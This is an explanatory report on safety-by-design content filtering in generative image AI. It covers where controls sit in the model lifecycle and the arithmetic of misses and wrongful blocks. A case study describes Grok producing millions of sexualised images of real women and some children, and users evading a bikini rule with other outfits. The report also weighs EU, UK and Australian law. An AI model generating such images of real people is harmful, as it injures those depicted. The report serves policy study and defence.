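# Safety-by-design requirements for content filtering in generative AI

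## What content filters do and what safety by design means

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video on request. Most requests are harmless, but these systems can also produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which includes synthetic images where the law says so), realistic sexual images of an identifiable person who never agreed to them (non-consensual intimate material), or working instructions for a weapon. Content filtering is any measure that stops a system from producing or delivering prohibited material. It includes screening the system's output, as well as measures applied to the training data and to the model itself.

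Safety by design is the principle that a company should assess and reduce foreseeable harms while it designs and builds a product, and for as long as the product is in use, instead of waiting for someone to report harm. Regulators and companies now apply the principle to generative AI, often as a demand that developers "build in" their filtering. That demand is vaguer than it sounds, and understanding why requires knowing how a model is made and at which points anyone can control its output.

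### From training data to a delivered picture

Pellworth is a fictional company with fifty staff and an image service about to launch. The service has a generator, which turns a written prompt into a picture, and an editor, which alters a photograph the user uploads. Pellworth trains its own model, runs a public website and sells access to other businesses. It expects customers in the EU, the UK, Australia and the United States, and has not decided whether to let people download the model.

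The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose system into six stages, which often overlap. Pellworth goes through all six.

Work begins with data collection and curation. Pellworth gathers captioned pictures, largely from the web, removes duplicates and converts the rest to a uniform format. Training data filtering, the removal of harmful material before a model learns from it, happens at this stage. If Pellworth removes pornography here, the model will train on far less of the material it needs to generate a convincing nude.

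Pre-training comes next and produces a base model. The model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and the training software changes them slightly each time the model gets an example wrong. The largest developers run this process for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips; Pellworth's run is far smaller. Content controls have little effect during the run, because what the model can draw depends mostly on its training data, and the weights contain no list of subjects from which an engineer could delete the forbidden ones.

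In post-training, developers refine the base model with smaller sets of chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline prohibited requests or answer only the safe part. The paper *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) describes two comparable methods for image generators. Developers can fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow task) until it no longer renders an unsafe concept, or steer each picture away from unsafe content while the model is generating it.

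Pellworth now has a model, but nobody can use it yet. System integration joins the model to everything else a product needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system around it, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers add run-time filters at this stage, which are separate classifiers or rules that check prompts or outputs while the system is in use. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a classmate to Pellworth's editor and asks for a version without clothes. One classifier checks the written request and another checks the photograph. If both allow the request, the model generates the picture, and a third classifier checks it before the user sees it. Any of the three classifiers can stop the job, and none of them changes the model's weights.

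At release, Pellworth decides who gets access and how. Visitors to the website and business customers who connect their own software send their requests through Pellworth's servers, and so through its filters. With an open-weight model, people can download the trained parameters, alter them and run the model on their own machines, where they don't have to run the filters.

After release, Pellworth can monitor and update its system by reading user reports, closing accounts, adjusting its filters and training the model further. It can also put a watermark, a hidden signal, into each picture so that others can trace where the picture came from. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, group safeguards by whether developers apply them in training, in the deployed product or in monitoring afterwards. They recommend using safeguards in layers,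 because each has gaps and a second layer may catch what the first misses. The residual risk is whatever still gets past all the layers.

### Who is who, and how to count the errors

The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the EU AI Act's definitions of two roles used throughout this report, provider and deployer. A provider is any organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. Pellworth is the provider of its image service. A deployer is an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority, such as an advertising agency whose staff make pictures with Pellworth's editor. Someone who plays with the editor at home is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A greeting-card shop that builds Pellworth's model into a card designer and sells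 it under the shop's own name appears to be a provider too, of the kind the Act calls a "downstream provider".

Filters make two kinds of error. A miss is prohibited material that a filter lets through, as when the editor returns the nude picture of the classmate. A wrongful block is a lawful, acceptable request or output that the system refuses or stops, as when the generator refuses a nurse's request for a drawing for a leaflet on breast examination. The violation rate is the share of outputs from a stated set of prompts that break the content rules. If Pellworth runs 1,000 test prompts and 12 of the resulting pictures break its rules, the rate is 1.2 per cent.

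The words "on a stated set of prompts" matter because the same filters can have very different violation rates on different sets. In an invented example, Pellworth receives 10,000 requests in a day, and 100 of them seek prohibited pictures. Its filters stop 90 of the 100, and they also stop 198 of the 9,900 lawful requests. If each of the 10 missed requests yields a prohibited picture, and a refusal counts as an output, the violation rate is 0.1 per cent over all the day's requests and 10 per cent over the prohibited requests alone.

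Wrongful blocks show a similar effect. The filters stopped only 2 per cent of lawful requests, but these made up 198 of the 288 requests they stopped, or more than two in three. In engineering terms, the filters had a recall of 90 per cent (the share of prohibited requests that they stopped) and a precision of 31 per cent (the share of stopped requests that were prohibited). High recall and poor precision can easily occur together when prohibited requests are rare.

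### Where safety by design comes from

Australia has contributed most to the principle of safety by design in online services. Its national online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began work on the principle in 2018. In *Safety by Design* (2019), a short sheet of principles, the regulator asks companies to treat user safety as a standard part of risk mitigation during development, "rather than retrofitting safety considerations after users have experienced online harm". The three principles are service provider responsibility, user empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. The steps listed under them include naming the people accountable for user safety, writing risk and impact assessments, setting safety controls to the strictest level by default, checking features for risks before release, and publishing a yearly account of the abuse that users report.

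These steps fit a social network better than a machine-learning model, as their date would suggest. On the *Safety by Design* programme page, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant compares them with seatbelts and airbags, which drivers now take for granted. The comparison can mislead because it suggests a physical part inside the machine, while much of the principles concerns management, such as who is responsible for what and what the company has documented. The principles also include detecting and removing illegal content, and Inman Grant praises firms that combine human moderators with automated tools. Filters that work alongside a product have therefore been part of safety by design from the beginning.

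In August 2023 the eSafety Commissioner published a position statement on generative AI. In the accompanying press release, *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, Commissioner Inman Grant warned that harms would grow unless industry embedded guardrails "from the outset". That month her office had received its first reports of students using the technology to make sexually explicit content and bully other students with it. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. After reports like these, a company launching a photo editor, as Pellworth is, can hardly call such use unforeseeable.

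The release's recommendations included properly resourced trust and safety teams, age assurance, red-teaming before deployment (deliberate attacks on one's own system to find its weak points), escalation routes to police and hotlines, and third-party audits. None of them specifies whether a guardrail should sit inside the model or around it. The eSafety Commissioner's *Generative AI* page, last updated in August 2026, also leaves this open, calling for safety measures "at every stage of the product lifecycle". *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World* (Howell, 2026) describes the Australian concept as a normative and policy framework, which seems right, since an engineer could not use it as a specification.

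Something closer to a specification came on 23 April 2024, when Thorn (2024), a nonprofit that builds technology to defend children from sexual abuse, announced a set of principles for generative AI together with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. The paper behind the announcement, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), takes over the Australian contrast with retrofitting almost word for word and spreads the idea over three phases of a model's life. (Its vocabulary differs from the EU's: an "AI provider" in the paper is an organisation that hosts models, and an "AI developer" is one that builds them.)

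Under "develop", companies commit to sourcing training data responsibly and keeping CSAM out of it, stress-testing models for their capacity to produce abuse material, and making the models' output traceable. Under "deploy", they commit to guarding their products against abusive content and conduct, assessing models before hosting them, and encouraging developers to take ownership of safety. "Maintain" covers removing harmful models and "nudifying" services from platforms and search results, funding research, and continuing to fight CSAM on their own services. The paper then lists detailed mitigations and rates the likely impact of each as "incremental" or "significant". These ratings are the paper's own estimates and are not based on measured results. The paper deals only with child sexual abuse, though it invites readers to apply the approach to other harms, including non-consensual intimate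 material of adults.

Thorn counted nine companies that signed on the day: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stability AI also named Amazon in its own statement. Invoke joined in July 2024, according to Portnoff in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. With Amazon and Invoke included, Thorn now lists eleven companies. Hugging Face, Inflection and Teleperformance helped write the paper but are not among the eleven.

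Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) explains that some signatories committed only to the principles, while others also committed to the detailed mitigations. Meta (2024) accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate". All the companies agreed to publish progress reports. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports, and Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to that, while the larger companies chose to report annually. These commitments are voluntary, but several jurisdictions now also impose legal duties.

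### Three meanings of "built in"

A regulator, a machine-learning researcher and a product manager may all want filtering "built in" and have different things in mind.

Many researchers use "safety by design" to mean safeguards in the model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that monitor and control a system in use. Bengio and colleagues list "safe-by-design methods" as examples of training interventions and put classifiers and guardrails in a separate, later layer. The eSafety Commissioner's principles would cover both, so whether the phrase includes run-time filters depends on the literature.

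"Built in" can also mean that a product has a working control on the day it launches, wherever in the system that control sits. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, released an official safety checker, which *Beyond the Safety Tax* classes as a filtering-based defence rather than an internal one. A service that launches with the checker switched on has a filter built into the product but not into the model's parameters. Filters can also affect the parameters when developers use them to censor training data. According to the same paper, Stable Diffusion's developers retrained the model on data censored in this way for version 2.1.

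The remaining sense of safety by design concerns the organisation's development process: whether someone assessed the risk early, whether that assessment shaped what the company built, and whether a named person is accountable for the outcome. This sense is the closest to the Australian original but also the hardest for outsiders to observe, because two companies can ship identical filters even if one spent months assessing risk and the other bought its filter in a hurry.

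The three come apart in practice, as five things that Pellworth might do make plain.

| What Pellworth does | In the parameters? | In the product at launch? | In the development process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes pornography from the training data because an early risk assessment called for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designs an upload filter together with the editor, following the same assessment | No | Yes | Yes |
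| Buys a ready-made prompt filter the week before launch, with no assessment | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tunes the model to remove a concept after a newspaper exposes misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Adds an output filter after the same newspaper story | No | No | No |

The upload filter in the second row causes most of the confusion. Pellworth planned it from the start and every customer encounters it, so it is built into the product and the process. But it isn't built into the model's parameters, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without it. The fourth row shows the reverse case, a late repair that changes the model itself. Safety by design covers a product's whole life, so the final answer in the last two rows would change to "yes" if Pellworth had learned of the problem from a monitoring routine it planned before launch rather than from a journalist.

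Each sense also requires different evidence. A tester has to prompt the model with every external filter switched off to learn what is in the parameters. Testing the product at launch requires the complete service as customers first received it. Evidence of the process comes from dated records of risk assessments, design decisions and who approved them, which prompting cannot reveal.

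## The argument over building safety in or adding it afterwards

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks a company should act before it receives complaints. They disagree about how much it must do before release, which part of the system should contain the controls, and how much material the law may require it to block. Four overlapping views recur, and the same person can hold more than one.

### Prevention, layers, context and free expression

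Regulators and child-safety groups start from the fact that some harm can't be reversed. If a boy posts a fake nude of a classmate, other pupils can save it before any moderator sees it, and deleting every copy later won't make them forget it. For this reason, Thorn and the eSafety Commissioner both contrast safety by design with retrofitting. Evidence on how platforms handle removal requests gives them some support. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes an earlier audit of the social network X, in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual content. X removed none of it in three weeks, but it quickly removed content reported on copyright grounds.

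EU law contains some of the same reasoning. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes X's duty to submit a risk assessment before deploying features with a critical impact on its risk profile. It is hard to know when a company has done enough, because much of the evidence about a new product comes from people using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed.

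Many researchers and AI laboratories don't trust any single control to work reliably, whether a company builds it in or adds it afterwards, and favour the layered safeguards that Bengio and colleagues recommend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitoring.

The case for layers is partly arithmetic. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a paper on the related problem of keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions, argues for stacking several techniques, each meant to suffice alone, instead of searching for one extremely dependable technique. Suppose each of Pellworth's three classifiers misses 10 per cent of prohibited requests. If their failures are independent, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of those requests, or one in 1,000.

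The arithmetic depends on whether the safety mechanisms are independent or share their failures, which is the question in the same paper's subtitle. The chance that all three classifiers miss a prohibited request is the first one's miss rate, times the share of those misses that the second also misses, times the share of the remainder that the third misses. If the last two shares are one half each, because all three classifiers learned to spot nudity and none learned to spot a wet shirt, then 2.5 per cent of prohibited requests get through, 25 times as many as before. Stacking filters also blocks more lawful requests. Three independent filters that each wrongly stop 2 per cent of lawful requests will together stop almost 6 per cent.

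Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the assumption that safety is a property of the model. In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it and for what. For example, a request for a persuasive business email doesn't reveal whether the sender will turn it into a phishing email by adding a malicious link. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in the filters that email services already run.

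Pictures raise the same problem, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the edit. When Fontana and colleagues tried to count non-consensual images, they could only sort requests by whether the user wrote about the subject as "me" or as somebody else. Their three annotators also sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or depicted a real person.

A deployed service can't verify consent either, though it does have the uploaded photograph, the earlier messages and the account history. The argument from context is weakest for CSAM, because no ordinary customer's purpose makes it acceptable. The argument is also little help with open-weight models, because their developers don't control the systems other people build around them. The disagreement with advocates of layered safeguards is narrower than it looks, since Narayanan was a senior adviser to the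 *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Kapoor was in its writing group.

Free-expression groups worry about what the state may compel. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights organisation, criticised the Take It Down Act when Congress passed it in April 2025. The Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request. The foundation objected that this duty reached well beyond the images the Act criminalises, and predicted that companies would rely on blunt automated filters that often flag lawful material. Its objection concerned removal after publication, but it also applies to generation and may be stronger there, because a user whose request Pellworth refuses has no picture to show anyone, unlike an author who can point to a removed post.

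Critics of this kind would limit mandates to clearly illegal material and leave the rest to companies and their customers. What counts as illegal can change, however. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, noted that British law already prohibited sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one, but that creating or requesting one would become unlawful only on 6 February 2026. The scope of a British mandate limited to illegal material would have changed on that date.

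### Grok's image editor

All four views applied to a real product that winter. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it has an account on X, which xAI owned at the time. Anyone could mention the account in a reply and get an answer in the same public thread. In December 2025 xAI added image editing. A user could now reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to remove her clothes, and the edited image would appear underneath, where she and everyone else could see it.

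Fontana and colleagues explain that this differed from earlier "nudifying" tools because a user on X needed only to post one public reply. Making such a picture used to require a specialised app or model, a source photograph, a private place to generate the image and somewhere to post it.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for *The New York Times* that requests to undress women and children surged in late December. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. On 3 January, Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from the account admitting "lapses in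 safeguards". Since a chatbot writes the account's posts, the admission is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew.

Three groups measured the content separately: *The New York Times*, the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the research organisation AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Who counted | What they examined | What they looked for | What they found |
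|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images posted from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images from about 11 days | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | About 65%, or 3 million; 101 images of children in the sample |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images, in a study published on 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images; 2% depicted people who looked 18 or younger |

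The percentages differ mainly because the categories do. None of the three methods, as their publishers describe them, tested whether the person depicted had consented, and a picture of an adult in swimwear is often lawful. The figure for children needs the most care. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate scaled its sample up to 4.6 million images, so the 101 sexualised pictures of children it found became an estimate of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would be a disaster. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which wrongly treats an estimate as a minimum and every sexualised image of a child as legally CSAM.

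### What X restricted, and what happened next

X's first restriction, which *The New York Times* dates to 8 January, limited Grok's image creation on the platform to users who paid for certain premium features. It did not restrict content, but the number of images fell significantly. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents by the researcher Lefkowitz, who argued that the paywall earned money from the feature without addressing the risk.

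On 14 January X went further and announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that requests for bikinis mostly failed, but requests for leotards and one-piece bathing suits still worked. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X on 15 January.

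The best later evidence comes from Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. From 19 February to 27 March 2026 they collected about two million public conversations with Grok, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had produced an image. Qwen3.5, an openly available AI model, flagged 2,643 of these as cases where Grok had fulfilled a request for intimate images of real people. A human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations analysed. Excluding 57 in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the figure to 2.94 per cent.

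That may be an undercount. The researchers tested Qwen3.5 on a sample that included only 100 of the more than 47,000 conversations it had not flagged. If it missed one case in every hundred unflagged conversations, the true figure would be nearer 4 per cent.

The 65 per cent and 3 per cent figures cannot show how much X's restrictions reduced the rate, because they measure different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted sexualised images of any kind, while the Delft group counted conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and got one. Nobody applied the Delft definition to the first week of January. The Delft study does show that the restrictions did not stop all such cases. They turned up throughout the five weeks, and on one day they exceeded 6 per cent of image conversations.

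### The proceedings in December 2026

Almost a year later, neither of the two main regulatory cases has produced a decision. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. In its last update, on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including its duty to assess the risk of such content properly (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It set aside the duties specific to children after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts reach some pornography. Ofcom has announced no provisional finding and has promised another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

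Ofcom can't use this case to examine how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images. The UK's Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through search, so it generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person in private, unless the picture is pornographic. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, but it has said it is unlikely to do so routinely because of the effect on free expression. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI. It covers an earlier stage than Ofcom's, including how xAI developed Grok and whether Grok had appropriate safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

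In the case it opened on 26 January, the European Commission is investigating whether X assessed Grok's risks before deployment, as well as whether it reduced them. Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". If the Commission agrees that X should have included Grok in the reports, it could find a failure of safety by design without deciding which filter X should have built.

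French authorities had opened an investigation by 5 January, and Conger and colleagues list India, Malaysia and the United States among the countries that did the same. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes three private lawsuits in the United States. A Wisconsin woman alleges that someone used Grok to make explicit images from a photograph of her at 14, and a group in Tennessee is suing over naked images made from school photographs. In California, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse. xAI denies responsibility and says that users generated the images. This answers the first two claims better than the third, which concerns the company's choice of training data. The EU has meanwhile banned AI tools for making such material, and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European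 Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### What the case can and cannot settle

X imposed a paywall and then a content rule within about two weeks of the surge. The account had posted more than four million images by the time the content rule took effect. If X could add these controls that quickly, it could probably have added them at launch, which is the case's strongest support for prevention before release.

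Advocates of layers and advocates of context can both find support in this case too. A rule on the X account did not affect the app, so a control inside the model might have blocked what X's rule missed. The public reply thread was a product decision, and it let people use an image generator to harass others in front of an audience. The worry about free expression is also real, since X's rule against bikini pictures of real people stops a woman from editing her own holiday photograph.

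Nobody knows how many of the three million images earlier safeguards would have prevented, because nobody has observed the same editor launched on the same platform with the safeguards in place. Several other things changed in the same few weeks. Musk promoted the feature to an enormous audience, then the paywall cut the number of users, and the news coverage may have attracted some people and deterred others. It is also unclear whether Grok ever had guardrails, which Vergnolle writes "were removed, or never built". The difference matters because a company that removes a working filter has a governance problem that better engineering at the outset wouldn't have solved.

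### Questions of fact behind the disagreement

People would disagree much less if they knew whether building controls in early reduces harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites laboratory work in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining ten times better than models with defences added later. But a model that produces less prohibited material in a test may not reduce the number of victims, because a frustrated user can switch to another tool. Measuring the effect on victims would require following users across services, which none of the Grok studies did.

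Any benefit may also fade as users adapt. In the Delft sample, collected five to ten weeks after X's rule against bikinis, requests to put someone in swimwear made up only 5.2 per cent of confirmed cases. Requests for other revealing or fetish outfits, such as bunny suits and latex, were far more common. Users may have learned to ask for whatever the rule didn't cover, but this is a guess without the same breakdown for early January. The operator of a hosted service can respond by changing its rules, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies already downloaded.

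The Delft study also gives a rough idea of how much lawful use a filter might block, although it didn't test one. If X had blocked everything that Qwen3.5 flagged, 42 per cent of the blocks would have been wrongful by the human annotator's judgement. Those 1,117 mistakes would have affected 2.3 per cent of all acceptable image conversations. Both figures are correct, but a free-expression group would probably quote the 42 per cent and a child-safety group the 2.3 per cent. Whether 2.3 per cent is too much depends on who is wrongly blocked and whether they can get the mistake corrected.

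Money is less of a constraint in the Grok case than it will be for smaller companies. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put its monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. A company of that size could have hired more. Pellworth, with fifty staff, can't set up a department for each layer, and a mandate written with xAI in mind might leave only larger firms in the market. The Delft group ran a capable detector on its own machines, which suggests that a company with a modest budget can afford detection after the fact, though checking every request without making users wait too long is harder.

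It is also hard to check whether a company has done what it claims. Outsiders could count Grok's images on X because the account posted them in public. They cannot do this for the app, and even on X their access is not secure. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* says that the platform blocked research into sexual images made without consent by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems. Evidence of what happened before launch is in internal documents on Grok. The Commission ordered X in January to preserve these documents until the end of 2026, according to Belga News Agency's *European Commission investigates Grok over sexual AI images*.

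## What the law requires of providers

The cases against X rest mainly on laws about platforms, but the EU ban that took effect on 2 December applies to the generator itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the EU bans. Point (ba) covers non-consensual intimate material and point (bb) covers CSAM. Australia and China also regulate generators, in quite different ways, while the UK and the US still concentrate on the people who make or share the pictures and the platforms that host them.

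### The EU test, step by step

Paragraph 1a of Article 5 narrows both prohibitions, and a provider can work through it in order.

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict that person in sexually explicit activity. The material is lawful if the person explicitly consented to that particular generation or edit, so agreeing to pose for the original photograph is not enough. Point (bb) takes its definition from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. It does not require an identifiable victim, so Pellworth's generator could produce material covered by point (bb) by drawing a child who does not exist.

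If a provider built the system to make prohibited material, the ban applies even if the system has safeguards. A company may still sell a tool for making sexual images of consenting adults, but under recital 12 of the regulation, it should distribute the tool in a way that lets it collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

Most providers, including Pellworth, do not intend their systems to produce prohibited output. For them, the test is whether such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features, "without requiring significant technical modification". The Act does not define "reproducible", but the word presumably excludes an image that nobody can generate again. Rewording a prompt can hardly count as a significant technical modification, though retraining the model might.

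If the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, the provider needs "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These must reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report. A provider without them is not allowed to put the system on the EU market.

Pellworth can comply with this order in two ways. It can remove enough pornography from its training data that the editor can't draw a convincing nude, in which case the prohibited outcome may not be reproducible and the adequacy of its filters wouldn't be at issue. Otherwise, it must rely on safeguards to prevent that outcome.

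### What "adequate" means

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use, from the training data to the period after release: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design and output controls, run-time guardrails on prompts, content classification and filtering, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a procedure for acting on reports. It leaves open which of these to use, and whether to put controls in the model's parameters or around them. The ban applies to placing a system on the market, so a provider that relies on a filter must have it in place before launch.

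Measures must be "reasonable" for the specific system. They count as adequate if they both align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. Copying industry practice is not enough if the practice doesn't work. Because the effect must be demonstrable, a provider with a good filter but no test records will struggle to show that it met the standard.

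Article 5(1a) requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a cautious provider would plan for the article's stricter wording.

In the invented Pellworth example, the filters stopped 90 of every 100 prohibited requests. Suppose each attempt to digitally undress a classmate has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting through. Someone who tries five times then has a 41 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵), and someone who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance. It would be hard to call that reliable prevention. If Pellworth suspends an account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 27 per cent without any improvement in the classifiers. That is still poor, and a real user who learns from each refusal would succeed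 more often than these figures suggest. Abuse detection, which is on the recital's list, does help, but Pellworth would also need better filters or a less capable model.

The duty to correct misuse continues after launch. If a victim reports a picture and Pellworth deletes it but leaves the same prompt working, it has not corrected the misuse. For providers that keep control of a system through a website or platform, the recital suggests methods of tracking and reporting misuse, within the limits of data-protection law. Under the recital, which corrections are reasonable also depends on how the provider released the system, including whether the release was open source.

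### Users, exclusions and fines

The rule for deployers is much narrower. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses Pellworth's editor for ordinary work does not break the rule, even if Pellworth's safeguards are inadequate or an employee gets a prohibited picture by accident. A teenager at home who uses a system to undress a classmate in a photograph is not a deployer, so national criminal law has to deal with that case. The greeting-card shop would have to pass the provider test for its own card designer.

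The regulation also excludes a good deal of material:

- Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies are outside point (ba), as are nudes that depict no identifiable person.
- Partial nudity is outside it too if the picture reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexually explicit activity. The recital counts exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts as intimate parts.
- Editing an existing intimate image is allowed if the edit doesn't increase exposure or change the nature of the sexual activity. A user may brighten such a picture or replace its background.
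- Clothing try-on and medical applications are allowed where they expose no intimate parts or the person explicitly consents, and doctors may sometimes act without consent, for example in an emergency.

The second exclusion matters most for cases like Grok's, because an ordinary bikini picture of an adult would usually be lawful under this rule. "Realistic" refers to the person, so an absurd setting doesn't exempt a picture that contains a credible likeness of a real woman. Point (bb) has a separate exception where national law gives someone a right to make the material, which can cover safety testing.

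Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the cap for large companies, and the lower one is the cap for small and medium-sized enterprises (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If Pellworth has a turnover of €8 million, its maximum fine is €560,000.

The regulation gives "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category, the lower cap for many other breaches but, oddly, not for this one. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million faces a fine of at most €3.5 million, while a small mid-cap with €60 million faces up to €35 million. A company's size affects its fine much more clearly than its duty, because the recital ties what is "reasonable" to the system and sets no lower safety standard for small providers.

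### Vague wording and uneven enforcement

Providers can fairly object that they can't tell in advance whether they comply. "Reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" and "sufficiently" have no numerical thresholds, and a company that misjudges what they require commits one of the Act's most serious breaches. This uncertainty also affects free expression, because it gives providers a reason to refuse lawful requests.

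The European Union states in recital 14 that the prohibitions are "closely tailored" and proportionate. For intimate material, they cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people. They exclude consensual material and require only reasonable and adequate safeguards from providers with no bad purpose. This reasonably answers the objection that the rule is too broad, but it is less helpful to a provider that wants to know how much prohibited material its filter can miss before the safeguards are inadequate.

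Recital 12 helps more because it refers to the state of the art, but that benchmark changes, and a company with fifty staff can't easily find out what the best laboratories do internally. The uncertainty affects only borderline cases, however. No numerical threshold is needed to judge a "nudifying" app, or an image editor that launches with no safeguards and undresses people on request.

Enforcement may be a bigger weakness. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing AI, alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. National authorities supervise the rest. Pellworth makes both its model and its service, so who supervises it depends on whether a small image model counts as general-purpose.

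The same regulation postpones the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027, partly because countries were late in setting up national authorities. It does not postpone the new ban, which those authorities must also enforce. A victim in a country with a slow or understaffed authority may therefore have a right that nobody is ready to enforce.

Where the AI Office is responsible, a national authority that suspects a breach must ask it to act. The AI Office must reply within four months, saying whether it will. If it acts, it can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for defying its decisions.

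### Australia: a list of controls

Australia had binding rules for generators almost two years earlier. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect on 22 December 2024, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists it as in force. "Designated internet services" is a broad category that includes most websites and apps. The standard applies to companies based anywhere, but only to the extent that they serve people in Australia.

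Its strictest duties for AI apply to "high impact generative AI" services, which let users produce material with machine learning and are capable of producing "high impact" material. For films, that means anything Australia's classification system would rate X18+ (real, explicit sex between consenting adults) or refuse to classify. A service falls outside the category if its controls make the risk of such output "immaterial".

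The eSafety Commissioner's *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024) treats a risk as immaterial if its consequences are insignificant or its likelihood is very low. The regulator considers the consequences of generating material such as child sexual abuse material almost always significant, so in practice the risk is immaterial only if it is very unlikely. It expects providers of general-purpose models to use matching tools and classifiers on the training data, prompts and outputs. Matching tools compare files with a database of known abuse material.

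A provider that has already installed good filters avoids the duty to install them. This is slightly circular, but it rewards providers for reducing risk before launch, and they must still assess their risk and defend the assessment if the regulator asks for it.

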